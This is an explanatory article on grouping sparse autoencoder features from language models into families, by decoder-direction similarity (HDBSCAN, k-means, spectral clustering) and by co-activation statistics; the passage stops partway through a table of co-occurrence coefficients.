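# Grouping sparse dictionary features into families and summarizing each family

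## What sparse dictionary features are and why they come in groups

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called features, that people can understand. One feature may activate on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another on the word "the" in mathematical prose. A large SAE has millions of features, and many are similar to one another, so researchers use a stated measure of similarity to group them into families. They then map the families and give each one a name or a short summary.

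### From activations to labeled features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called the activation vector. You can picture this vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Most of the individual numbers are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied a one-layer model and found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They attribute this to superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction. This works because only a few properties are present at any moment.

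An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its first half, the encoder, computes a score for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here x is the activation vector, wᵢ and aᵢ are weights that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature is active, or "fires", when its score is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

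The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the thing that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it fires, and b is a constant. The full set of directions is the dictionary. In the classic version, training holds every dᵢ to length 1 and minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + … + fₙ(x)).

The left term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The right term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which makes almost all the scores zero for any given token. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) penalize the number of active features instead of their total strength, but the trade-off is much the same.

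This procedure doesn't show what a feature stands for, so researchers look at the texts on which it fires most strongly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments. When there are thousands of features, a language model has to read the texts instead. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a list of passages that activated a feature to varying degrees and asked for an explanation that fit them. The resulting line of text is the feature's label.

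A feature's label is a guess based on a sample of texts, so it can be wrong. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feature, active on the word "growing", whose automatic label looked somewhat off because its top texts suggested that it fires on verbs that take a body part as an argument. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2021 test in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in the language model BERT. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from the model's own coordinates and 82% of those from random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. It is therefore easy to come up with a convincing description even for a random direction, so having one does not show that a direction is special.

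### Too many to read

Bricken and colleagues did most of their detailed analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. About 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving around 12 million to examine.

More recent releases tend to cover many layers. McDougall and colleagues cover every layer of five Gemma 3 models from Google, with between 16,000 and a million features per SAE. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does the same for seven Qwen models. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, it supplies about 80,000 features on each of 64 layers, or more than five million in total. Reading their labels at one minute each would take more than forty working years.

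If the features were five million unrelated facts there would be little to do about this except search. They are not unrelated, though, and the simplest way to see it is to compare their directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so a cosine of 0.5 is already high. Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries trained on the small model GPT-2, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. One pair of features across the two had a cosine of 0.99 and fired strongly on the same inputs. A feature for the phrase "make sure" existed only in the larger dictionary, and its nearest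 neighbors in the smaller one had cosines of about 0.3 with it.

Clustering is any procedure that sorts items into groups so that the members of a group are closer to each other than to items outside it. This requires a definite measure of closeness, such as cosine similarity.

### Feature splitting

The best-known group of features concerns base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer model. The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The one with 4,096 had three, which together covered the tokens that the single feature had fired on, and the one with 16,384 had many more. This replacement of a broad feature with several narrower ones in a larger dictionary is called feature splitting.

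The three features at the middle size differed in ways the researchers could interpret. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The digit feature predicted much the same next tokens as the letter feature, but it gave far less weight to another digit, probably because the tokenizer would already have merged two neighboring digits into one token. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the third feature until they noticed its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It was firing on base64 strings that encode ordinary ASCII text, a distinction the researchers had not been looking for.

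Other features split as the base64 feature did. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose split into versions for particular fields, and a feature for words beginning with the letter P split into versions for P in various contexts. Features can also merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the pattern is messier than a family tree. The researchers mapped the directions from all three dictionaries together using UMAP, a method for projecting high-dimensional points into two dimensions. The base64 features formed one tight cluster and the Arabic script features formed another. Features with similar meanings had small angles between their directions.

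Some new features in a larger dictionary do not come from splitting. When Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 features had no close counterpart among the smaller one's 768. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions. The remaining features mostly represented what the smaller dictionary already captured, but in finer detail, and this splitting produces crowds of similar features.

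### Two explanations of splitting

Bricken and colleagues interpreted splitting as a sign of structure in the model. They conjectured that there is an idealized set of "true features", which an SAE of unlimited size would return, and that the model packs many of these very close together in sets. A small dictionary has too few entries to represent each one separately, so it returns a single feature that combines all those in a set.

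Their explanation is that the model packs similar features together because they have similar effects. For example, several features might fire on periods, each in a slightly different context. All of them should predict a token that starts with a space and a capital letter, so they need to push the network's neurons in roughly the same way, which gives them similar directions. If this is right, the choice of dictionary size doesn't matter very much, because a small dictionary summarizes a large one.

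Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, interprets the same evidence differently. On this view, the model has separate ingredients, such as "the token is 'the'" and "this is mathematical prose", and the sparsity penalty leads the SAE to learn common combinations of them. Suppose the directions of those two ingredients, t and m, are at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features would each have to fire at 1, for a total penalty of 2. One composite feature pointing along t + m could reconstruct the same vector by firing at √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. A wide dictionary has room for such composite features.

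Composites also look like a family. Suppose there is also a physics ingredient p at right angles to the others, and a second composite along t + p. The cosine between "the in mathematics" and "the in physics" is then 0.5, because they share the ingredient t. Both explanations therefore predict tight clusters of similar features, so finding such clusters doesn't show which is correct.

Later work has mostly supported Till's side, at least as an explanation of why dictionaries split. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary to see whether the features themselves break into parts, and many did. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science and scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick that feature out of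 five, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also points out that the method works on decoder weights without testing activations or interventions. The result shows that the directions can be decomposed into interpretable parts, but not whether the model uses those parts.

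The same review describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that used no language model. They generated data from two clusters of points in 100 dimensions, so the right number of features was two. For a wide range of penalty strengths, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features still scored better on the training objective than the best two-feature dictionary, which means the objective rewarded splitting features even though the clusters had no finer structure.

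*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyzes this theoretically. Suppose a "labrador" feature fires only when a "dog" feature does. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary under the classic objective cannot contain both, whatever the angle between them, unless they are identical. It has to replace them with features that exclude one another, such as "labrador" and "dog of some other kind". If the dictionary is large enough, there is an optimal solution with one feature per data point. This casts doubt on the hope that an unlimited dictionary would return the true features, since in the limit it returns more or less the data.

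The proof concerns ideal solutions, which real SAEs only approximate, but Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 SAE and found none that broke the condition on text like its training data. There is also practical evidence that a feature can fail to activate where a narrower one activates instead. In the Gemma 2 case that the review reports, a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short" because a feature for "short" had absorbed that role, so anyone relying on the S feature alone would have missed the word.

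The base64 distinctions may still be real. The finer features found by Bricken and colleagues did predict different next words. The machine-learning feature for "the" favored "dataset" and "classifier", while the general one favored "denominator" and "remainder". But a composite with a machine-learning ingredient would do that too. If the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues is right, a family is a set of closely packed features that the model itself distinguishes. If the members are instead composites, they share an ingredient, and one feature can belong to several families, as Einstein belongs with both the scientists and the Germans.

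### Three senses of "related"

So far "related" has mostly meant "pointing in a similar direction". It can also mean that two features fire together, or that their labels describe similar things. Features related in one of these ways are often related in the others. Leask and colleagues compared decoder cosine with similarity of firing across their two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries. For pairs with a cosine above 0.5, cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in firing similarity. This is convenient because comparing directions takes much less compute than recording activity over a large body of text.

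The measures give different results for the base64 family. The letter feature and the digit feature point in similar directions, and a sensible label for either would mention base64. But they prefer different tokens, so they should seldom fire on the same one, even though they appear in the same documents. Whether they "fire together" therefore depends on whether one looks at single tokens or whole documents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a feature family as several units that tend to activate together, and splitting as the division of a broad unit into narrower ones that barely overlap. Under these definitions, the features produced by a clean split are not a family when activation is measured token by token.

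Features can also be active together when their directions are dissimilar. The directions of "the" and "mathematical prose" in Till's example are nearly at right angles, but both features would be active throughout a math textbook. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Bhalla and colleagues found a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B, where statistics on which features fire together separated the groups for colors, days and temperatures, but cosine similarity between decoder directions did not.

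Features that fire on the same tokens can seem to have different effects on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues matched features between two separately trained models and found a pair whose firing correlated at 0.98 but whose effects on next-token scores correlated negatively. Both features were for an abbreviation of the journal PLOS ONE, and both strongly predicted the period that follows it. Bricken and colleagues attributed most of the negative correlation to noise, because the effects differed on tokens that were implausible anyway.

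Descriptions introduce their own errors, because a label can be wrong or too coarse. Working out what the ASCII feature was doing took some investigation. A labeling model that missed the clue of the six spaces would probably label it "base64 text", which is also the obvious label for the broad feature in the 512-feature dictionary. Grouping by description would then treat the two features as the same.

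## Grouping features by the similarity of their decoder directions

Comparing decoder directions is the least compute-intensive way to group features because it requires only the SAE's weights. Leask and colleagues also prefer this measure because it reflects a feature's effect on the reconstruction.

### Computing the similarities

The procedure first divides each decoder vector by its length, so that only the vectors' directions are compared. In some SAEs the vectors already have length 1. Templeton and colleagues instead let the lengths vary during training and multiplied each feature's sparsity penalty by the length of its decoder vector, so their dictionaries need this step. If the n normalized vectors are the rows of a matrix U, the entry in row i and column j of UUᵀ is cos(dᵢ, dⱼ).

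Comparing one feature with all the others is fast even when there are millions of them, but comparing all pairs takes much more work. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and one of 34 million features has more than 500 trillion. At the larger size, it makes sense to store only the closest few neighbors of each feature. A researcher can then read the neighborhood of one chosen feature, or run a clustering algorithm that divides the whole dictionary into families.

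It helps to know how high a cosine would be by chance. If we rotate the space so that a fixed unit vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector in d dimensions is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square is 1/d on average. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d.

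Google's small model Gemma-2-2b has activation vectors of 2,304 numbers, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.021. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore about 14 standard deviations from zero. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, it is about 8 standard deviations from zero.

A feature's nearest neighbor is the closest of many candidates, so chance alone would give it a somewhat higher cosine than a randomly chosen pair. Among 16,384 random directions in Gemma's space, the closest one to a given feature would typically have a cosine of roughly 0.08, about 4 standard deviations above the mean. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) plots the cosine between each feature and its nearest neighbor for several SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The values were well above what random directions would give,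 although few features had a nearly identical neighbor.

Two features can beat this baseline without sharing a topic, because the calculation assumes that directions spread evenly through the space, and they may not. Suppose every decoder direction had a cosine of 0.4 with some common axis. Two otherwise unrelated features would then have a cosine of 0.4² = 0.16 with each other, nearly eight standard deviations above zero in Gemma-2-2b. So a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could come from something that most features in the dictionary share.

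The very highest cosines can also be misleading. In some of the Gemma SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbor. In the one SAE the researchers checked, all of those neighbors were dead, meaning they never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live features fired on single digits or letters. The researchers had no explanation, but wondered whether training had made one feature in each pair go dead once the two got too close. Anyone clustering a dictionary should probably remove dead features first, because otherwise some of the tightest families will be pairs with one dead member.

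Crowding is also uneven, and the features that contribute most to the reconstruction are especially likely to have close relatives. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ranked the features of each SAE by their average share of the total activation and counted pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter belonged, on average, to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active feature.

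### Neighborhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues explored the best-known neighborhoods in 2024. They pooled the features of three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and looked at the features near a few features of interest.

Features for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, lie close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are further away, and features for tourist attractions in other parts of the world, such as the Isle of Skye and the Médoc wine region, are further still. The same neighborhood shows feature splitting. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Not everything in a neighborhood comes from splitting, since the two larger dictionaries also have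 a group of earthquake features with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.

The neighborhood of an immunology feature had more internal structure. One cluster was about people with weakened immune systems. In one direction from it were features for specific diseases such as colds and flu, then immune responses, then the organs involved. In another direction were features for microscopic parts of the immune system, such as immunoglobulins, and then for techniques such as vaccination. Immunity in the legal and social sense formed a separate cluster, far from the rest. A third neighborhood, around a feature for inner conflict, did not separate into clean clusters, but its regions had different themes. Balancing tradeoffs was near opposing principles and legal conflict, while emotional struggle and guilt were further away.

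The researchers picked these three examples and knew the central feature when they read its neighbors, so the examples don't measure how often neighborhoods make sense. They do show why the boundary of a family is hard to draw. Relatedness to the Golden Gate Bridge fades gradually from Alcatraz to Yosemite to the Isle of Skye, with no obvious cutoff. A clustering algorithm has to choose one, while a list of neighbors can leave that choice to the reader.

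### How HDBSCAN works

Several attempts to cluster decoder directions use HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves the points between them ungrouped. The hdbscan library's documentation divides the algorithm into five steps.

It begins by adjusting the distances. For decoder directions, a natural distance is 1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ), which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles. The core distance of a feature is its distance to its kth nearest neighbor, where k is a small number that the user sets. A feature in a crowd has a small core distance and an isolated one has a large core distance. The algorithm then replaces the distance between two features a and b with their mutual reachability distance, for which *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) gives the formula

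max{core(a), core(b), distance(a, b)}.

Suppose features a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the distance between them is 0.4. Feature a is in a dense region and has a core distance of 0.3, while b has few close neighbors and a core distance of 0.8. Their mutual reachability distance is the largest of these three values, 0.8. Using this distance moves isolated features farther from all others and leaves distances within dense regions almost unchanged.

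The next step is to connect all the features into a minimum spanning tree, the network without loops that joins every feature with the smallest total distance. Cutting its links one at a time, from longest to shortest, breaks the tree into smaller and smaller pieces. The pieces form a hierarchy, with the whole dictionary at the top and single features at the bottom.

Most splits in this hierarchy separate only one or two features from the edge of a larger group, so the user sets a minimum cluster size. If a split separates fewer features than that, the algorithm removes them from the cluster and keeps the rest as the same cluster. It counts a split as real only if both pieces reach the minimum size.

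Finally, the algorithm has to choose which levels of the hierarchy to report. It prefers clusters that survive over a wide range of distances. The usual score for a cluster C is

stability(C) = Σ (1/εᵢ − 1/ε_C),

where the sum runs over the features in C, ε_C is the distance at which the cluster first appears as we move down the hierarchy, and εᵢ is the smaller distance at which feature i leaves it. If a cluster scores higher than its sub-clusters put together, it stays whole. Otherwise the algorithm reports the sub-clusters.

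As *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) points out, this removes the need to choose one distance threshold for the whole dataset, which matters when some clusters are denser than others. In a dictionary, for example, the base64 features might form a tight group and the immunology features a loose one.

HDBSCAN labels any feature outside the chosen clusters "noise". *Clustering without clusters* (2026), which applies the algorithm to recordings of brain activity, warns that this label does not mean a point is bad data. A feature labeled noise may have a clear meaning but too few close neighbors. The paper also counts it as an advantage that HDBSCAN can find one cluster or none, whereas other methods always produce as many clusters as the user requests.

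### Good clusters and a lot of noise

Bricken and colleagues used HDBSCAN in 2023 to group the features of their one-layer model. They combined the decoder directions from their dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 features, and used UMAP to reduce these 4,608 directions from 512 dimensions to 10, with cosine similarity and 15 nearest neighbors. They then ran HDBSCAN on the result with a minimum cluster size of 3. The clusters helped to sort the features in an interactive map so that related ones appeared next to each other.

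A later team asked whether the decoder weights alone were enough to find families. They ran HDBSCAN on the full decoder directions of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, using cosine similarity as the distance measure, and plotted the results with UMAP.

Some of the clusters were very good. One from the first layer of GPT-2 Small contained 17 features, all for compass directions, including one that fires on "northern", one on "southern" and one on "Western". A cluster of five features from a middle layer covered different uses of the word "side". Another covered senses of "point", as in percentage points and points scored in a game, and one contained features for days of the week.

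These families differ in what their features share. "Northern" and "southern" are opposites, but they belong to one category and appear in similar sentences. The "side" features share a word but not a meaning. Close decoder directions can therefore reflect a shared category or a shared spelling, so someone who wants families organized by topic will also get some organized by vocabulary.

HDBSCAN left more than 90% of the features unassigned, as noise, at every layer of Gemma-2-2b. Each dictionary has about 16,000 features, so fewer than roughly 1,600 per layer joined a family. GPT-2 Small did better, but even at its best layer only about 35% of features joined a cluster, and with some settings its last layer was as bad as Gemma. The team had hoped that the noise would collect the uninteresting features, such as the many that fire on the markers at the beginning and end of a text, but in Gemma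 it contained too much of the dictionary to be useful for that.

The team also chose which examples of good clusters to show. They did not count how many clusters made sense, so we know the method can find real families but not how reliable it is on the small part of the dictionary it covers.

Nearly all features have neighbors far closer than chance, yet HDBSCAN labels most features as noise. One likely reason is that HDBSCAN relies on contrast in density. If relatedness fades gradually, as it does around the Golden Gate Bridge feature, there are few dense groups separated by sparse regions. High-dimensional spaces make this worse. A feature whose nearest neighbors have cosines of 0.3, 0.28 and 0.27 is at nearly the same distance from all of them, and not much further from the next several hundred features.

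Reducing the directions with UMAP first should lower the amount of noise. UMAP links each feature to a fixed number of neighbors, however distant they are, and then pulls linked features together, so even an isolated feature ends up near others. But some of the resulting density may come from UMAP rather than the dictionary. The two teams' results don't show how large this effect is, because the teams used different models, numbers of dimensions and parts of the network. A fair test would run both methods on the same SAE.

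The team that got the noisy results suggested instead using the clusters as starting points and attaching the leftover features to them through their nearest neighbors. They also proposed treating a cluster as a stand-in for one feature of a smaller dictionary. On this view, the 17 compass features are what a single "compass direction" feature would split into, and clustering reverses the split without training a second SAE. The idea is appealing, but a family in a large dictionary doesn't always correspond to a single feature in a small one, as with the earthquake features in Claude.

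### Other ways to cluster

The most common alternative is k-means. The user chooses a number of clusters K, and the algorithm places K centers among the features. It assigns each feature to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its features, and repeats this until nothing changes. The aim is to minimize

Σₖ Σ_{i in cluster k} ‖dᵢ − μₖ‖²,

where μₖ is the center of cluster k. For vectors of length 1, ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖² = 2 − 2cos(dᵢ, dⱼ), so k-means on normalized decoder directions also groups features by cosine similarity.

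K-means assigns every feature to a family, so none are left over as noise. Isolated features join the family with the nearest center, even if it isn't very near, and dilute that family. *Machine Learning in Acoustics* (2025) notes that the method also assumes clusters are round and about equally large, and that a bad choice of K can give misleading results. Dictionaries don't fit these assumptions well, because one San Francisco feature splits into eleven and other features hardly split at all. K-subspace clustering, a variant that *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies to decoder directions, replaces each center with a low-dimensional subspace.

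Agglomerative clustering starts with each feature as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The user then cuts the resulting tree at some height to get families. The tree nests smaller families inside larger ones, which suits a dictionary with several levels of detail, but the result depends a lot on how one measures the distance between two clusters. If it is the distance between their closest members, a chain of small steps can join features that are far apart. For example, if features A and B have a cosine of 0.5, and so do B and C, then each of these pairs is 60 degrees apart, but A and C can be as much as 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5. Cutting the tree at 60 degrees would still put all three in one family.

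HDBSCAN uses a version of this closest-member rule, with distances adjusted partly to prevent such chains. The team that clustered features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b also tried k-means and agglomerative clustering, with mixed results.

A simpler related method links any two features whose cosine exceeds a threshold and calls each connected group a family. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses a version that links each feature only to its closest few neighbors, which limits the chains of links that can join dissimilar features. The paper also uses spectral clustering, which starts from a similar network but divides it differently. Let W be the matrix of link strengths, such as positive cosines, and D the diagonal matrix of each feature's total link strength. The eigenvectors of D − W with the smallest eigenvalues take nearly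 the same value for features that share many strong links. The algorithm uses each feature's values on those eigenvectors as its new coordinates, then usually runs k-means on them. Because these coordinates depend on all the links, one stray link is less likely to merge two families. Spectral clustering still requires choosing the number of clusters.

The researchers turned each cluster into a subspace by running the SAE on real activations and finding the main directions along which the cluster's contribution varied. These subspaces scored significantly better than those from the baseline methods, so the clusters were probably at least somewhat meaningful.

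Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, used spectral clustering on GPT-2 decoders. On Mistral-7B, they linked features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more and treated each connected group as a cluster. The median ratio of features in a cluster to dimensions it occupies was between about 1.7 and 2.2, so a family of ten features might occupy only five or six dimensions. We'd expect this if the features in a family are different mixtures of a few shared components.

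All of these methods look for fairly small groups. In 2024, researchers who trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small and GPT-4 looked for structure at the largest scale, asking whether the features fall into blocks that use different parts of the activation space. They applied a singular value decomposition to the matrix of encoder vectors, which gives a set of perpendicular axes and each feature's coordinates on them. They squared the normalized coordinates to measure how much each feature uses each axis, regardless of sign, and sorted the features so that those using similar axes were next to each other.

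The features divided into two broad subspaces with a fuzzy boundary. About 25% of the features lay mostly in a subspace with 25% of the dimensions, and the other 75% lay mostly in the remaining dimensions. Features in the smaller group tended to fire on fewer different tokens, effectively under 100 each, while some in the larger group fired on up to 1,000. The main division in the space may therefore be between features for particular words and features for broader contexts.

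This isn't quite clustering by decoder direction. The encoder vectors started out parallel to the decoder directions, but training could move them apart. Two features can also be at right angles to each other and still be in the same group, as long as they use the same axes. The researchers also noted that encoder vectors in the smaller group tended to be longer, which may have helped the decomposition separate the groups. Two groups are too few to help anyone browse millions of features.

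### What close directions do not show

If decoder similarity is a good basis for families, features with similar decoder directions should have similar meanings. Zhang and Wang checked this by having one language model label each feature and a second model turn the labels into vectors, so that similar labels had similar vectors. Across 95,206 feature pairs from 136 SAEs, the rank correlation between decoder similarity and label similarity was 0.42, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs.

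This relationship is dependable but loose. Some of the looseness must come from the labels, which a small model wrote under a 15-word limit, so the true correlation between direction and meaning could well be higher. Still, a high cosine is better evidence about a group of pairs on average than about any particular pair.

Conversely, related features can have unrelated directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examines SAEs for Google's Gemini and picks out the best available feature for each of 23 word beginnings, such as "ac" and "ak". These features plausibly form a family, but the median cosine between them was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008, practically a right angle, in one of 131,072. Clustering by direction would have some chance of finding this family in the smaller dictionary and almost none in the larger one. The larger SAE also allowed twice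 as many features to be active at once, so size may not be the only cause. The researchers also did not require each feature to be a good detector of its prefix. Still, the result shows that families found at one dictionary size may not be there at another.

Decoder similarity is also a weak indicator of which features cause others to fire. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied how features in one layer of the small model Pythia-160M give rise to features in the next. They looked for triples in which a feature already present and a feature in the update that the next layer adds together predict a third feature in the result. They then deleted the update feature's contribution and measured how much the third feature changed.

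The effect was strong, at least two standard deviations, in 38,125 triples. In 88% of these, neither of the two earlier features had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the third. Even a threshold of 0.4 would have missed 62% of them. Strong effects were still more likely when the cosine was high. They appeared in 70% of triples where the update feature and the third feature had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of triples overall.

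In Gemma-3-4B, the share below 0.7 was only 54%, in a test limited to the 30,000 most promising triples. These comparisons are between different dictionaries, so they don't directly test families within one dictionary. But they do suggest that a family of similar directions will usually leave out many of the features that work together to produce a result.

Perhaps the most important gap is that this method ignores the encoder, which determines when features fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn exactly the right decoder direction for a feature that almost never fires, because the encoder activates a competing feature instead. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that their three base64 features had similar decoder directions but encoder vectors that were further apart, which helps the SAE distinguish the three cases.

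Zhang and Wang found that among pairs of features with closely aligned decoder directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions in the text. In another 15.3%, one feature's positions were largely contained within the other's. Leask and colleagues found a closer match between direction and firing, but they compared features across two dictionaries, where the same feature can appear in both. Within a single dictionary, one feature could replace two that always fire together, at a lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore tends to remove such pairs, and the similar features that remain are more likely to fire in different places.

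For example, two features in a Pythia-160M dictionary have decoder directions with a cosine of 0.74. The first fires on "the", and the second on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times, which is 2% of the positions where either was active. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both made the word "aim" more likely, by similar amounts, and the overall changes in the model's output had a cosine of 0.94. In this one example, the features with similar decoder directions also had similar effects on the output, even though they rarely fired together.

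## Grouping features that fire together

Grouping features by their activity would probably separate pairs such as the features for "the" and for possessives in Pythia-160M, which have similar directions but rarely fire together. It can also group features with dissimilar directions. This method requires running the model over a large body of text and recording which features fire.

### Counting joint activations

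A score just above zero may mean very little, so researchers often count a feature as firing only above a higher threshold. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, required a score above 1 for an SAE on Gemma-2-2b. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, used a threshold of 1.5 on GPT-2 Small to reduce noise. These thresholds don't carry over from one model to another, because the size of the scores depends on the size of the activations.

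We then cut the text into windows, which can be single tokens, fixed-length blocks or whole documents. Suppose F is a table with one row per window and one column per feature, with a 1 where the feature fires and a 0 where it doesn't. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix FᵀF is the number of windows in which features i and j both fire, and the diagonal gives the number of windows in which each feature fires.

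A few tokens can distort these counts. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found strong co-activation on the token that marks the start of each text. This pushed their cutoff for separating features into groups very high, so they ignored activations on start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens.

The counts also depend on the choice of text. If a corpus contains no computer code, features for Python and JavaScript will hardly ever fire, so clustering won't show that they belong together. Families based on co-activation therefore depend on the corpus as well as the SAE, unlike decoder directions, which are a fixed property of the SAE.

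Reading much into the features that fire on any one text is also risky. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and compared the sets of active features before and after. How much the set changed did not match how much conceptual change people see. Counting over many thousands of texts should average out some of this mismatch, but not any part that recurs from text to text.

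### How the window shapes the families

If the window is a single token, two features count as firing together only when both fire at the same position in the text. The resulting families tend to reflect grammar and word form. If the window is a block of a few hundred tokens, the features only have to fire somewhere in the same block, so the families tend to reflect topic. For example, the base64 letter and digit features would often fire in the same block but rarely on the same token.

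A longer window also makes common features look more common. If a feature fires on 1 token in 1,000, independently from token to token, the chance that it fires at least once in a block of 256 tokens is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. For a feature that fires on 1 token in 100, it is 92%. Real features fire in bursts, so the true figures are lower, but a feature for commas will still be active in almost every block of English prose. It therefore fires in the same blocks as nearly every other feature, and raw counts of joint firing are of little use for finding the features it is related to.

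Using whole documents can also make unrelated features look related, because documents differ in length. Suppose half the documents are long and half are short, and two unrelated features each fire in 40% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones. Each feature fires in 25% of all documents, so we would expect them to fire together in 6.25%. They actually fire together in 8.5%, the average of 16% and 1%, only because long documents give both features more chances to fire. Using blocks of equal length avoids this problem.

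Another method groups features by the words around their activations rather than by how often they fire together. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) did this for a GPT-2 Small SAE on a small synthetic corpus. For each feature, it built a network of the tokens most frequent near strong activations, linking tokens that occur close together, and then grouped features with similar networks. The families were mostly about the form of the text: heavy punctuation, particular languages and scripts, and code templates. Clustering by decoder cosine did not recover them. The paper presents the method as a complement to existing ones, which seems right for a proof of concept.

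### Five ways to score a pair

Raw counts favor features that fire often, so the next step is to turn them into a score. For two features A and B, let m₁₁, m₁₀, m₀₁, and m₀₀ be the numbers of windows in which both fire, only A fires, only B fires, and neither fires, respectively. Let a = m₁₁ + m₁₀ and b = m₁₁ + m₀₁ be the total counts for A and B, and let n be the number of windows. Li and colleagues compared five coefficients that use only these numbers.

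Suppose there are 10,000 blocks. Feature A fires in 200 of them, B fires in 150, and both fire in 120. Then m₁₁ = 120, m₁₀ = 80, m₀₁ = 30 and m₀₀ = 9,770. If A and B were unrelated, we would expect them to share 200 × 150 / 10,000 = 3 blocks. The table gives the coefficients for both cases. Its last column is for two unrelated features that each fire in 9,000 blocks and share 8,100, the number expected by chance.

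| Coefficient | Formula | 120 shared | 3 shared (chance) | Two common features (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | m₁₁ / (m₁₁ + m₁₀ + m₀₁) | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Dice | 2m₁₁ / (a + b) | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Overlap | m₁₁ / min(a, b) | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
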